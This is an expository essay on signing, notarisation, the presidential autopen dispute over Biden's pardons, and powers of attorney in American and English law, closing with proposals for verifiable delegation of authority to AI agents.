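But it would have slowed him down. If each oath had taken two minutes, 10,000 of them would have taken more than 330 hours, about twice what one person works in a month. To keep the formality, GMAC would have had to hire more signers or file fewer cases. The 2012 settlement addressed both problems by requiring signers to have personal knowledge based on a review of the records and forbidding servicers to pay staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste.

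State officials report that some notaries still fail to require signers to appear in person, according to the National Notary Association's *Conference discusses AI, notarization errors and disability laws affecting Notaries in 2025* (2025). The officials found these errors because they inspect documents bound for use abroad, and most notarised documents never get that inspection. People who approve an AI agent's requests could fail in a similar way, by approving them without reading them.

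### Notarising by video

Remote online notarisation lets the signer appear before the notary by live video. Virginia was the first state to allow it, under a law that took effect in 2012, and most others followed during or after the pandemic. Typically, the signer first uploads the document to a commercial platform and proves their identity. The National Notary Association's *Digitally Disguised* (2024) describes the two usual identity tests. In credential analysis, the signer photographs both sides of a driving licence or passport, and an outside company checks whether it looks genuine. The signer then answers questions drawn from their credit and personal history, such as the size of their mortgage last month. Most states require four correct answers out of five within two minutes.

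The notary then joins by video, compares the person on the screen with the identity document, and asks about the transaction much as in an office. The signer adds an electronic signature while the notary watches. The notary attaches a certificate and an electronic stamp, then seals the file so that later changes can be detected. This is usually done by computing a short code from the file's entire contents and locking that code with a cryptographic key. If someone changes even one digit in the price, the file will no longer match the code. The seal cannot show that the right person signed.

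Finally, the platform or the notary stores a recording of the session. Alabama requires notaries to keep it for seven years. The recording must include a clear image of any identity document and of the act of signing, and a description of how the notary verified the signer's identity.

A recording can prove what a paper certificate only states. If GMAC had needed a video of Stephan swearing to each affidavit, it would have had either thousands of short recordings or an obvious gap, and an inspector could have checked a sample in an afternoon. In a dispute over the father's house, a judge could watch him answer the notary's questions. But the recording could miss coaching off camera, as with video wills, and would not show whether the father had read the deed. Seven years is also a short time to keep a recording of a land transfer, because a family may discover a suspicious transfer only when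 the owner dies, after the recording is gone.

*Remote closings are increasing, but fraud risks are following close behind* (Sexton, 2026) cites the Mortgage Bankers Association's count of 45 states, plus the District of Columbia, where remote online notarisation is legal. The National Notary Association had already counted 47 in 2024. The two counts probably differ in what they include. Alabama, for instance, lets the signer appear by video but requires the notary to sign in ink. California authorised online notarisation in 2023 but has until January 2030 to implement it fully.

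Because state rules differ, a county office or court may question a document notarised by video elsewhere. The SECURE Notarization Act, a federal bill, would authorise remote notarisation nationwide, set minimum standards for it, and require states and federal courts to recognise it. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in July 2022, in a package approved by 336 votes to 90 (National Mortgage Professional, *U.S. House Passes SECURE Notarization Act*), and another in February 2023 (National Association of Home Builders, *House Approves Remote Notary Bill*, 2023), but neither became law. Members of both chambers reintroduced the bill in spring 2025, and by July 2026 it had not left committee in either, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries.

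### Deepfakes and older kinds of impersonation

Impostors have long fooled notaries in person. A common target is vacant land, whose owner may not notice for months that someone has sold it. Deepfakes, which are computer-generated video or audio imitating a real person, give impostors a way to fool notaries by video too. In 2024 the National Notary Association knew of no attempt to use one in a remote notarisation, but it considered the threat real. An impostor could put a false face over their own, clone the owner's voice, and feed the result into the session through a "virtual camera", software that the computer treats as a webcam.

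They would still have to get past the identity tests, which is harder for a stranger than for a relative. A brother who has the owner's passport and knows the family's addresses could answer many of the questions, or whisper the answers to an accomplice. The questions may also be a poor defence against software, because an AI agent with access to someone's email and bank account could find last month's mortgage balance in seconds. The agent might also answer for a user who just wanted to save time.

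Many states let a notary skip these tests when the notary already knows the signer. Knowing the signer was once the best check available, but it may be the weakest over video, because an impostor has to imitate only a face and a voice. Virginia stopped accepting personal knowledge as proof of identity in July 2026, but Alabama's new act still allows it, even for remote signers.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests impersonation is increasing, but little of it concerns notaries. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) reports that the identity company Entrust detected 165% more deepfakes than a year earlier. That figure covers online identity checks in general, many of them for bank accounts, and better detection could account for part of the rise. Sexton interviewed Elise Kessler, a New York property lawyer who had asked several title insurers'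 claims departments about remote closings. They told her fraud was increasing, but the article gives no numbers.

Kessler said "I would never do a remote notary", but she also worried about notarisation in person. Some lenders pay a freelance notary about $50 to visit a borrower's home, where nobody else involved in the loan sees who signs. A careful video session with two identity tests and a recording may well be safer than that visit. Without fraud rates for both methods, we can't yet conclude that video has made notarisation less secure overall.

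Platforms have responded by testing whether a live person is in front of the camera. In an active test, the signer has to turn their head or smile, which alerts an impostor to the check. A passive test measures natural signs, such as how the pupils react to light, without alerting the signer. In 2024, the National Notary Association also advised notaries to watch for lips out of step with the voice or skin that looks too young for the person, but better deepfakes will show fewer of these faults. One platform, Secured Signing, now repeats its face matching throughout the session to catch an impostor who takes over after the real person has passed the first check (Jadhav, 2026, *Secured Signing adds continuous identity checks to remote notarization*).

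Alabama's act, in force since October 2026, also requires a notary working by video to refuse to continue if the connection is not secure, if the signer's image appears to be artificially generated, or if the signer seems confused or under pressure. When a signer seems confused or under pressure in person, the notary may refuse but does not have to. The National Notary Association's *AL Senate Bill 292* (2026) rightly criticises this difference, because a frightened signer needs the same protection in either setting. The act's title also mentions a ban on notarising some deeds by video, but its sections on notaries contain no such ban.

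Other proposals do not depend on the notary spotting a fake. NASS (2026), the association of state officials who oversee most American notaries, described a Uniform Law Commission study of deed fraud. The study committee concluded that no single measure would be enough. Its options included alerting owners when someone files a document about their land, letting them freeze the title, and requiring a second form of authentication for notarial acts. An alert would reach the real owner no matter how convincing the impostor was, but possibly after the buyer's money was gone.

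### Deeds in England and Wales

English law relies on ordinary witnesses for most domestic deeds, which people use to transfer land, grant mortgages and make promises without getting anything in return. Under section 1 of the Law of Property (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1989, an individual must sign a deed "in the presence of a witness who attests the signature". If someone else signs at the individual's direction, two witnesses must be present.

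*Electronic Execution of Documents* (Law Commission, 2019) concluded that a witness to a deed must be physically present rather than watching by video, even when everyone signs electronically. The Act does not mention video, and the Commission was not confident that a court would read "presence" to include it. The Commission also thought deeds were too important to leave people unsure whether theirs were valid. A buyer might learn years later that a mortgage or transfer had never taken effect as a deed.

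This was mainly a view about what the existing wording means. The Commission did not rule out video witnessing, and recommended that a group of experts examine the practical and technical problems before the government considered changing the law. Its 2025 proposals for electronic wills would allow witnesses to attend by video, so it evidently does not think physical presence is always necessary.

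English courts sometimes enforce a deed even though the witness was absent when it was signed. In *Shah v Shah* (2001), the witness signed shortly after the signers did, without having seen them sign. The Court of Appeal did not let the signers avoid the deed on that ground, because they had delivered a document that appeared to be properly witnessed and the other side had relied on it. The witnessing rule therefore gives signers less protection than it seems to, at least once someone else has acted on the deed.

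### Whether software can appear

American notary statutes generally do not allow software to be a notary. The model statute defines a notary public as "an individual", as does the Maine Legislature's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2023). The word ordinarily means a human being, as in the English draft Bill on wills, and the model statute uses it for signers too. An acknowledgment is a declaration by an individual, and a company makes one through a human officer. An AI agent could negotiate the sale of a warehouse and prepare the deed, but someone with authority would still have to appear before the notary and acknowledge it.

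A program could not vouch for a signer's identity either, because a witness who does that must take an oath. In England, the 1989 Act does not define "witness", but a rule requiring physical presence and an attesting signature is hard to apply to anything except a human.

No American state appears to have passed a law that expressly bars software from acting as a notary or appearing as a signer. Lawmakers may have thought such a law unnecessary, but NASS warned in January 2026 that existing laws may not deal adequately with AI's role in notarisation. Alabama's rule on artificial images comes closest to an express ban. It was written to stop impostors, but its wording would also cover a signer who openly sent an AI-generated likeness to speak for them, and perhaps a signer using a heavy video filter.

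States can also drop the notary requirement. A 2026 Utah law lets counties accept digitally authenticated records in place of notarised ones, under standards the law sets. Maryland has stopped requiring a notarised bill of sale for certain used vehicles, and Oklahoma has exempted many electronic vehicle records from notarisation. An AI agent could handle more of the paperwork for these transactions because nobody has to appear before a notary.

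## The presidential autopen: deciding and signing

An autopen holds a pen and traces a stored copy of the president's signature, so a president can study and approve a document without ever touching it. This is the reverse of what Jeffrey Stephan did when he signed foreclosure affidavits by hand without reading them. Lyndon Johnson was the first president to publicise the machine's use, in 1968, according to a memorandum by House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025). Government lawyers have long treated deciding and signing as separate acts. A recent fight over pardons has shown how hard it can be to prove that a president decided something when a machine signed it.

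### Signing by another's hand

Under the Constitution, a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". In 2005 the White House asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether an aide could put the president's signature on a bill. The office concluded in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) that an aide could, as long as the president had personally decided to approve the bill. The opinion guides the executive branch but is not a court ruling.

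It relies on what "sign" meant to lawyers when the Constitution was written. English and American judges followed a "principle of signatures", under which people could sign by someone else's hand. *Combe's Case* (1614) held that a person acting under another's authority should act in that other person's name. Later judges read *Lord Lovelace's Case* (1632) to mean that one seal on the records of a royal forest was as good as a seal from every officer, if they all agreed to it. Chief Justice Holt held in 1701 that a man could orally tell someone else to write his name on a bill of exchange (an order to pay money), with the same effect as if he had written it himself.

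Deeds were harder to sign this way, because the helper generally needed authority under seal unless the principal was in the room. Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1839 that a principal who was present signed as much as if they had held the pen while another person guided their hand. The same idea lies behind the rule that lets someone else sign a will in the testator's presence. In 1848 a North Carolina court considered a deed that a woman had signed for a man who was elsewhere. The court said that he could not know she was doing what he had told her, and had to rely on his trust in her and on her word afterwards.

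American government lawyers applied the principle to officials. In 1824, when illness left the Treasury Secretary unable to write, Attorney General William Wirt advised that the Secretary could use a stamp, or have someone apply it in front of him, because he could still see well enough to notice if someone swapped one paper for another. By 1917 the government's lawyers no longer required the official to be present. The Farm Loan Commissioner could have a government printer engrave his signature on bonds identified by number, as long as this was his "own conscious and deliberate act" and he had satisfied himself that the certificate on them was true.

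When President Woodrow Wilson was too ill to sign the commissions of many new diplomats, a Justice Department lawyer advised informally that the Secretary of State could sign in his name. Wilson had apparently chosen these diplomats before he fell ill, so the signatures only carried out his decisions, though some historians have questioned who was making decisions in the White House during his illness.

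The 2005 opinion concluded from this history that a specific instruction can replace the principal's presence. Being present let principals control what others did in their name, and an aide told to sign one particular bill has nothing left to choose. The president must still decide whether to approve the bill. In 1855 Attorney General Caleb Cushing compared that approval to a senator's vote, which nobody else can cast. A bill that an aide signed with the aide's own name would not become law.

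But every president until then had signed bills by hand, and some of the office's earlier opinions had suggested that they had to. At least twice, officials flew a bill overseas for the president to sign, once to China and once to Turkey. The 2005 opinion attributes the old practice to technology, since for most of American history a president could not study a bill without having it delivered. This does not explain the later flights very well. The Turkey trip was in 1999, when the office was considering a proposal to fax the bill to the president, so legal caution must have played some part.

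The opinion makes a better argument from the same clause of the Constitution, which says that a president who rejects a bill "shall return it" to Congress. Presidents send a messenger to do this, and it would be odd if they could veto a bill from abroad but could approve one only by signing it by hand.

### Pardons without a signature

The Constitution requires a signature for bills but not for clemency, which includes pardons (forgiving a crime) and commutations (shortening a sentence). A 1929 Justice Department memo, quoted by PolitiFact, advised that a pardoned man should receive some token of his pardon. According to the memo, a copy of the president's signature would be enough if the official in charge of the records certified that the president had issued or directed the pardon.

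In 2024 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Virginia, wrote that nothing in the Constitution limits commutations to those made "through a documented writing". A president could therefore commute a sentence aloud, although the prisoner would need some way to prove it. On this view, an autopen signature on a clemency warrant (the document that records the grant) is evidence that the president decided to grant clemency. A defective signature would not void the grant, but it could weaken the recipient's proof.

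### The dispute over Biden's warrants

President Joe Biden issued 51 clemency warrants covering 4,245 people, and 32 of the warrants carried autopen signatures, according to Racket News' *Timeline*. In June 2025, President Donald Trump ordered an investigation into whether Biden's aides had used the machine to hide his mental decline.

Republicans on the House Oversight Committee published their own 100-page report that October. They concluded that senior aides had exercised presidential power without direct authorisation, and said the committee would regard autopen actions as void unless there was evidence that Biden had taken them. They demanded "contemporaneous, written approval traceable to the president's own consent" (quoted in The Federalist, 2025).

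The committee's strongest evidence concerns record-keeping. Biden's staff gave him a binder of memos to sign or initial when he approved or rejected an action. The Post Millennial reports that the committee found gaps in the record of who had held the binder, and cases where nobody had written down his approval. Neera Tanden, who ran the White House paper flow until 2023, reportedly testified that she could order autopen signatures but did not know who in the inner circle gave final clearance. She also said the system came from earlier administrations, according to Legal Insurrection.

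The committee put most weight on the pardons of 19 January 2025, Biden's last full day in office, some of which went to members of his family. The New York Sun's *Oversight Committee Calls on DOJ To Investigate Legitimacy of Biden Pardons* describes the report's account, in which the pardons apparently came out of an in-person meeting that nobody recorded at the time. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, then verbally approved using the autopen for them, and an adviser emailed staff to confirm that he had. The email is good evidence that Zients authorised the autopen, but it does not show what Biden had said at the meeting.

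The committee's Democrats replied that Biden had authorised every executive action. They said that none of the 14 witnesses could confirm that the autopen had been used for an order or clemency grant without his knowledge, and that Zients had described "many, many meetings" about pardons. The committee never subpoenaed Biden, but he told *The New York Times* that he "made every decision", as the Daily Herald reports.

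Brown and Cappelletti (2025), in the Associated Press article *Republicans unveil report advancing contested claims suggesting White House officials enacted policies*, found no "concrete evidence" in the Republican report that aides had conspired to enact policies without Biden's knowledge, or that he was unaware of pardons signed in his name. A CNN article carried by KRDO reached a similar conclusion about the pardons.

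The Democrats' evidence also has limits. Most of it is testimony from aides whose own conduct was under investigation. Three of the 14 witnesses, including Biden's doctor, invoked the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination and refused to answer questions. Their refusal does not prove wrongdoing, but it means they did not support Biden's account. The evidence made public so far shows poor records of some decisions, especially the last ones, but does not show that anyone else made them.

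### From the declaration to the courts

In late November 2025, Trump announced that he was ending Biden's autopen-signed actions. James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, welcomed the news. In another post in December, Trump declared all such documents "null, void, and of no further force or effect" and told people with pardons or commutations that these had been "fully and completely terminated", according to Democracy Docket's *Trump Claims Former President Joe Biden's Pardons Are Invalid*.

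A post alone does not send anyone back to prison, because the government would have to arrest or prosecute the person, who could then rely on the pardon in court. A federal court wrote in 1869 that nobody can revoke a completed pardon, so the government would have to argue that Biden never granted this one. Brian Kalt, a law professor interviewed by PolitiFact, thinks the Justice Department would have to prove that Biden had not authorised it. That reverses the committee's rule, under which a gap in the files counts against the pardon.

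John Malcolm of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, also expected a court test only if Trump acted against someone. The Daily Signal's *What's Next After Trump Voids Biden Autopen Orders?* reports that he gave the example of Trump setting an execution date for one of the 37 death-row prisoners whose sentences Biden had commuted. No court appears to have ruled on the autopen warrants by early December 2026.

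Reports conflict on whether the criminal inquiry has ended. In March 2026 CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* cited an unnamed source who said federal prosecutors in Washington had dropped the case because they could not find a legal basis for pursuing it. But in Rabinowitz and Reid's *Justice Department autopen investigation isn't over yet, official says*, an unnamed senior Justice Department official told CNN that prosecutors were still examining whether aides had gone beyond what Biden authorised. The official conceded that "smart people in the room" did not think a president was barred from using the autopen for pardons.

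Trump has since softened his position on at least one pardon. In July 2026 he said he respected Biden's pardon of Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist, according to *Trump Says He 'Respects' Biden's Anthony Fauci Pardon* (Bryant, 2026). *Trump Just Said What He Will Do About Biden's Autopen Pardon* (Charles, 2026) reports that he still doubted the use of the autopen but would not challenge the pardon.

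By then Fauci had repeatedly invoked the Fifth Amendment before a Senate committee. People who face no risk of prosecution normally have to testify. But Raw Story's *Trump's voided presidential pardon backfires in Fauci fight* (2026) reports that Bill Shipley, a former prosecutor who supports Trump, said the campaign against the pardons had given Fauci a legal reason to refuse.

### A record that would settle it

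A good record would show who made the decision, the exact text they approved, when they approved it and who ran the machine. Government lawyers worked out most of this decades ago. In 1926 one wrote that the record should show that a new postmaster was "the choice of the President". In 1954 another suggested that the president sign a memo naming each new federal marshal, after which a machine could sign their commissions. The president would sign only once but still choose every marshal. *Written Questions for Theodore Wold* (Schmitt, 2025) quotes a Senate witness who expected to find something similar in Biden's files, either a covering memo or a briefing book with the president's own signature. The 2005 opinion originally had a footnote with advice on putting its method into practice, but the published version omits it.

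The exact wording of a grant matters because it determines who gets out of prison and when. Internal emails show Justice Department officials struggling to interpret and correct some of Biden's grants, which had bypassed the office that normally vets them (Schemmel, 2026, *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting*). If an official corrects a name or a sentence after the president has approved the warrant, it may be unclear whether the president approved the corrected version. The White House could attach the final text to the memo, or use the kind of code that seals an electronically notarised file, so that any later change would be obvious.

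The time of the president's decision can also matter. Biden's term ended at noon on 20 January 2025, so a pardon he decided on that afternoon would have had no legal effect. A log of the autopen's use would show when it signed and at whose request, but the time of the president's approval needs to be recorded separately.

A dated page listing the names of the people pardoned on 19 January, with Biden's initials on it, would probably have ended most of the argument. It would not have shown how carefully he had thought about the pardons, but neither would signing them by hand.

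A president could reasonably order staff to keep such a record for every use of the autopen. But making the record a condition of a valid pardon, as the House committee's approach comes close to doing, would be a mistake, because someone who has left prison cannot repair a gap in the White House files. Lord Mansfield complained that the formalities for wills defeated more honest wills than forged ones, and this rule could likewise defeat more genuine pardons than forged ones.

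### When the machine chooses the terms

An aide loads the signature into an autopen and places the paper, and the machine only copies the signature. It cannot add a name to the list of prisoners to be released. An AI agent, by contrast, could review prisoners' files, choose whom to release, write the warrants and then send them for signature.

An agent's drafting causes no special difficulty if the president approves the final text. Presidents have always signed documents that other people wrote, and the agent's work would have the same standing as a staff member's. A problem arises if the agent can still make choices after the president has finished. The 2005 opinion covers an aide who performs a "ministerial act", one that leaves the aide nothing to decide, so it doesn't support an agent that is still picking names.

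In most private business, the distinction between deciding and signing would not matter, because people can delegate both. An email program may even add the signature automatically. The distinction matters when the law requires a personal decision, as it does for approving bills. Both sides in the autopen dispute assume that pardons require one too.

Suppose a president wants to release people serving long sentences for drug offences. If the president gives the agent forty names, the agent only has to prepare the papers. The president might instead tell it to release everyone who has served at least ten years for possession and has no other conviction. The president may not know anyone on the resulting list, but two careful clerks working separately from the same files would produce the same list, so it can fairly be called the president's decision. If the instruction is to release everyone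 who "has been punished enough", the clerks would produce different lists. The president would have chosen a policy and left the decisions about individuals to whoever applied it.

This suggests that a broad instruction stops counting as a personal decision when carrying it out requires choices that the principal has not made and on which careful people could differ. Courts do not seem to have adopted this or any other test for clemency.

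Comer has proposed a stricter test. When he criticised Biden for commuting about 1,500 sentences as a group, he said that "the president himself has to know who he's pardoning". The committee's Democrats answered that Trump had pardoned more than 1,500 people convicted over the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 as a single category, and had called a case-by-case review "very, very cumbersome". Comer's rule would put those pardons in doubt as well. Under the two-clerks test, most of Trump's pardons would probably stand, since court records show who was convicted of what. Biden's commutations would stand if he had fixed the criteria and aides had only applied them.

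Even a precise rule will apply to cases its author did not foresee. For example, a prisoner who qualifies for release might have been charged last week with attacking a guard. An agent would be following the rule if it released the prisoner, but quietly leaving the name off would be making a decision that belongs to the president. The agent should refer the case back to the president, which software can do easily. Two copies of the same AI model should not replace the two clerks, since they may agree only because they share the same tendencies.

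A president could also let the agent choose freely and then adopt its list. Wirt wrote in 1824 that adopting a signature written by someone else "makes it a man's own", and adopting a list could work similarly. But an agent could put 4,000 warrants on a screen, each with a plausible reason, above one button that approves them all. The 1917 opinion allowed the Farm Loan Commissioner to approve bonds in bulk, provided he had satisfied himself that the certificate was true. He could do that without studying each bond because bonds in a series are nearly identical. But prisoners' cases differ, so pressing the button would show little more than trust in the agent.

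Wirt's worry that someone might swap the papers applies to software too. An agent that both writes the warrants and controls the signature could change a name after the president had approved the list, either by mistake or because someone had tampered with the agent. The White House could prevent this by giving the signature to a separate, much simpler program that signs only the exact file the president approved and cannot edit it.

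## Powers of attorney: the formal act of delegating

A president can have someone else sign a bill but must personally decide to approve it. In private life, people can usually delegate both steps with a document called a power of attorney. A widow might sign one in favour of her son, who can then handle most of her ordinary business for years without bringing her anything to sign. He can pay her bills, renew her insurance, dispute her gas bill and move her savings, but he cannot make her will, marry on her behalf or cast her vote. The law requires much more formality for granting this authority than for using it.

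The son is her "attorney", an old word for someone who acts in another person's place, and he need not be a lawyer. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute from NCCUSL (now the Uniform Law Commission), uses "agent" to avoid that confusion. "Agent" can now also be confusing, because an AI agent cannot be an agent under this statute. An agent must be a "person", meaning a human being, a company or some other legal entity.

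### Written authority for written acts

If the law requires an act to be in writing, authority to do that act often has to be in writing too. American lawyers call this the equal dignity rule. In California, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, spoken authority is enough for any purpose except entering into "a contract required by law to be in writing". Without this rule, someone could sign a landowner's name to a contract and claim the owner had authorized it verbally. The court would then have to weigh the kind of testimony that a written contract is supposed to make unnecessary.

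The rule can be hard on people who deal with an employee without seeing any written authority. In a 1974 case published on Justia, a California appeal court denied any recovery to a plaintiff who relied on a lease with Gulf Oil, because the company's employee had no written authority to make one.

The Supreme Court of California's *Estate of Stephens* (2002) tests the limits of the rule. Austin Stephens, who was losing his sight, gave his daughter Shirley a power of attorney in 1989 to sell, convey and transfer his land. By 1991 he was blind, and he decided to make her a joint owner of his house so that she would own all of it when he died. In front of a neighbour, he told her to sign his name on the deed, and she did so when he was not there.

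The court held that Shirley had no written authority for this. A power to convey land is for the principal's benefit and does not cover giving the land away, especially not to the attorney. Stephens had told several people afterwards that he approved, but that approval also had to be in writing.

Even so, the court upheld the deed. It treated Shirley as an amanuensis, someone who writes another person's name without deciding anything, so the signature counted as her father's own. Because a dishonest relative could exploit this exception, the court presumed a signature was invalid if the person who wrote it stood to gain. Shirley's side had to prove she had only carried out her father's instruction, and the evidence was overwhelming. A county employee had telephoned Stephens to ask whether he meant the house as a gift, and he had said yes.

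Government lawyers drew a similar distinction for the autopen, reasoning that a helper who exercises no discretion needs less formal authority than one who makes choices. An AI agent that negotiates the price of a house makes many choices. If the equal dignity rule applied to it, telling the agent aloud to take any reasonable offer would not be enough, though a typed and saved instruction might be. But a court could instead treat the software as the seller's tool, and then there would be no separate agent who needed authority.

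### Making a lasting power of attorney in England

An ordinary English power of attorney ends when the principal loses mental capacity, which is when many people most need help, but a lasting power of attorney continues. Since the widow may then be unable to notice what her son is doing, English law requires several checks when the power is set up. These are set out in Schedule 1 to the Mental Capacity Act 2005 and in the Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian Regulations 2007.

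The widow first reads the official explanation on the form, or has someone read it to her. She must state that she intends the authority to continue after she loses capacity. These steps are meant to caution her, and how well they do so depends on how well she understands the explanation. She then signs in front of a witness, who adds a name and address. Her son cannot be the witness if he is to be her attorney. The witness guards against forgery and can answer a court's questions later, as with a will.

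Next, a "certificate provider" must give an opinion on whether she understands the purpose of the document and the scope of the authority, whether anyone is using fraud or undue pressure, and whether anything else would prevent her from creating the power. A will needs no such certificate, and an American notary checks much less. The provider must either have known her personally for at least two years or have relevant professional skills, such as those of a doctor, solicitor or social worker. The regulations exclude her family, her son's family, either one's business partners and employees, and anyone who runs or works in her care home. *The role of a certificate provider for a lasting power of attorney*, written for nurses, advises meeting the principal in private if possible, where she is more likely to speak freely if she is afraid of her son.

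The son then reads the same explanation and signs before a witness, stating that he understands his duties, including the duty to act in her best interests. This makes it harder for him to claim later that he thought the money was his.

Finally, somebody must apply to register the document with the Public Guardian, the official who supervises these powers. It has no effect until it is registered. The applicant must notify the people the widow has named on the form, who can number up to five. If the son applies, the Public Guardian also writes to her, and must explain the letter to her in a suitable way if there is good reason to. Objectors have three weeks to respond, and registration normally has to wait four weeks. This gives a daughter who learns from the notice that her brother is about to control their mother's savings time to go to court. If the widow herself objects, registration stops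 unless a court finds that she lacks the capacity to object.

The notice requirement has a large gap because the widow may choose to name nobody to be notified. The regulations used to require a second certificate in that case, but no longer do. A son who fills in the form for her can suggest leaving that part blank, and her protection then depends on a single certificate provider.

A document that breaks these rules generally gives the attorney no powers, according to the explanatory notes to the Act. But the Public Guardian can overlook trivial differences from the official form, and a court can accept the wrong form if the people who signed it meant to create a lasting power. So Parliament has already given judges a limited version of the dispensing power that the Law Commission wants for wills.

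### Certificates without an opinion

As with notaries, a certificate from someone who did not make the proper checks looks the same as a genuine one. WTLR's *TA v The Public Guardian* (2024) summarises a case in which a woman, KA, made two lasting powers in 2021 naming one daughter as her only attorney. The certificate provider was a close friend of KA and the daughter's former mother-in-law. The friend told investigators that she had asked KA whether she was happy with the documents, and that KA had expressed no wishes about who her attorneys should be or how they should act. Later that year, the Public Guardian's inquiries suggested that KA wanted all three of her children to act together.

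The High Court judge upheld a decision that both powers were invalid. The certificate provider must actually form an opinion on each point, and a court may check whether they did. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *LPAs* says bluntly that the provider must "actually engage their brain". The judge at first instance, whom Wyard (2024) quotes in *Court of Protection Property and Affairs Update*, had said that the provider must take some steps to find out and cannot just witness a signature.

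The certificate provider's character can matter too. *Fraudster turned will writer "should not have certified LPAs"* (Rose, 2026) reports that the Court of Protection cancelled six lasting powers because a convicted fraudster had certified them, although the regulations' list of excluded people does not mention criminals. The fraudster belonged to the Society of Will Writers, so his clients may have had little reason to doubt him.

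These rulings give the certificate some force, but they come late. If the principal has lost capacity by the time a court cancels her power, she cannot make another, and someone may have to ask the court to appoint a deputy to manage her affairs. Empty certificates would be cheaper to catch at registration, perhaps by asking the provider what they asked the principal and what she answered.

Parliament has approved other changes, which LexisNexis' *Lasting powers of attorney* explains will allow digital signing and identity checks, let only the principal apply for registration, and widen the group of people who can object. The official text of the Powers of Attorney Act 2023 still marked these reforms as "prospective" in April 2026. Identity checks should make it harder to invent a principal, but they will do less to protect a real principal whom a relative is pressuring to sign.

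### Abuse, and banks that say no

Nobody knows how many attorneys steal. Professional Adviser's *Advisers urged to remain 'alert' as LPA financial misconduct complaints rise* (2026) reports, from a freedom of information request, that complaints of financial misconduct under lasting powers have reached a record of almost 12,000. These are allegations, and millions of people have made such powers. The total could be rising because there are more attorneys or because more relatives know where to complain. It could also be far below the true number of thefts, because a principal with dementia may not notice missing money, and the person who took it may be the only one who sees her bank statements.

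Report Fraud's *Trusted family members, friends, and carers stole £51 million from pensioners* gives the City of London Police's total for thefts by people close to the victim. Many of the thieves may never have held a power of attorney, since a relative with a bank card and its PIN can steal without one.

Banks could guard against abuse by examining every attorney closely, but that would also leave honest ones unable to pay for a parent's care. Which?'s *Power of attorney system to go online* describes a 2022 investigation that found British banks often caused attorneys avoidable problems. American lawyers had the same complaint when the Uniform Law Commission was preparing its model statute. A survey of lawyers who handled estates and older clients' affairs received 371 replies from 44 jurisdictions. More than 70% wanted safeguards against abuse, and more than 70% also wanted penalties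 for those who refuse to honour a power. The survey did not measure how often abuse or refusals occurred.

The model statute requires only the principal's signature for a valid power, but makes notarised powers harder for a bank to refuse. A bank that receives a notarised power has seven business days to accept it or ask for supporting documents, such as the attorney's sworn statement of facts or a lawyer's opinion. Once it receives them, it has another five business days to accept the power. If it refuses without a good reason, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the legal costs. It may refuse if it honestly believes that the power is invalid, or if someone has reported suspected abuse by the attorney to the authorities. States may choose a narrower version that penalises banks only for refusing powers on the standard form.

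In return, the bank does not have to investigate the attorney. The drafters relied instead on the attorney's duties, court review and tighter rules about what a principal must state explicitly when granting the power.

### Powers that a principal must grant by name

Those tighter rules are in section 201. A principal can give general authority in a few words, even by letting the attorney do everything the principal could do. General authority covers ordinary business such as running bank accounts, selling land, dealing with insurance, paying taxes and bringing lawsuits. It does not include the following acts, which the document must mention expressly:

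- creating, changing or ending a trust during the principal's lifetime;
- making a gift;
- creating or changing rights of survivorship, which let one co-owner take everything when another dies;
- creating or changing a beneficiary designation, such as the name of the person who will receive a life insurance payment;
- delegating the attorney's authority to somebody else;
- waiving the principal's right to benefit under a joint and survivor annuity, a pension that continues for the survivor of a couple;
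- using powers that the principal holds on behalf of others, for example as a trustee, if the principal is free to delegate them;
- disclaiming property, such as an inheritance (optional for each state).

The reason, according to NCCUSL's official comments, is that these acts endanger the principal's property and estate plan. For example, a widow's will may divide everything equally between her son and daughter, while most of her savings are in an account that passes to whoever is named on the bank's form. If the son, as her agent, could name himself on that form under his general authority, the will might have almost nothing left to divide. He cannot make a will for her, but changing the form would have much the same effect and need no witnesses.

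The optional standard form puts a warning before these powers and requires the principal to initial each one separately. Even an express power to make gifts has default limits on how much each recipient can get. An attorney who is not the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant cannot use these powers to benefit themselves unless the document allows it. Counsel Stack's *Utah § 75A-2-201* (2026) contains Utah's current version of the express-grant rule.

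Section 201 is a sensible way to stop a vague document from authorising disastrous acts. It does not stop an attorney from taking cash, which was already a breach of duty. The model statute also has no certificate provider, so a son who can pressure his mother into signing can probably pressure her into initialling every box.

### Ending the authority

An English principal who still has capacity can revoke a lasting power, but must notify both the attorney and the Public Guardian. The Public Guardian cancels the registration after checking that the principal has taken the necessary legal steps. The power also ends when the principal dies, and her bankruptcy ends it as it applies to her property. After a cancellation, the original and any official copies must go back to the Public Guardian.

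Under the American model, authority ends on the principal's death, on revocation, on any end date in the document, or when its purpose is complete. By default, a spouse's authority also ends when either spouse files for divorce. A power does not lapse because of its age alone, even after twenty years. A new power does not cancel an old one unless it says so, because the principal may want one attorney for general business and another for a single house sale.

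Revoking a power is harder in practice. A photocopy generally has the same force as the original. Someone who relies on a power in good faith, without actual knowledge that it has ended, can hold the principal to the transaction. If the widow revoked her son's authority on Monday, he could still use a copy on Tuesday at a bank she had forgotten to tell.

### Verifiable authority for AI agents

People who let an AI agent book their holidays are delegating too, usually without a document that the airline could inspect. If the agent uses its owner's login, the airline may not know that it is dealing with software, let alone what the owner has allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digital document that would provide this information, based on the technology that already lets people use one account to log in to many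 sites.

The traveller would first log in to an identity provider such as Google, which issues a signed digital record, called a token, identifying the traveller. The traveller would then register the agent, which gets its own identity token. This can include a description of the agent's abilities and limits, and the company that supplies the agent could register it automatically. Next, the traveller would sign a delegation token that refers to both identities, setting out what the agent may do, when the authority expires and where to check whether the traveller has withdrawn it. The airline would verify the tokens with the identity provider before letting the agent do anything.

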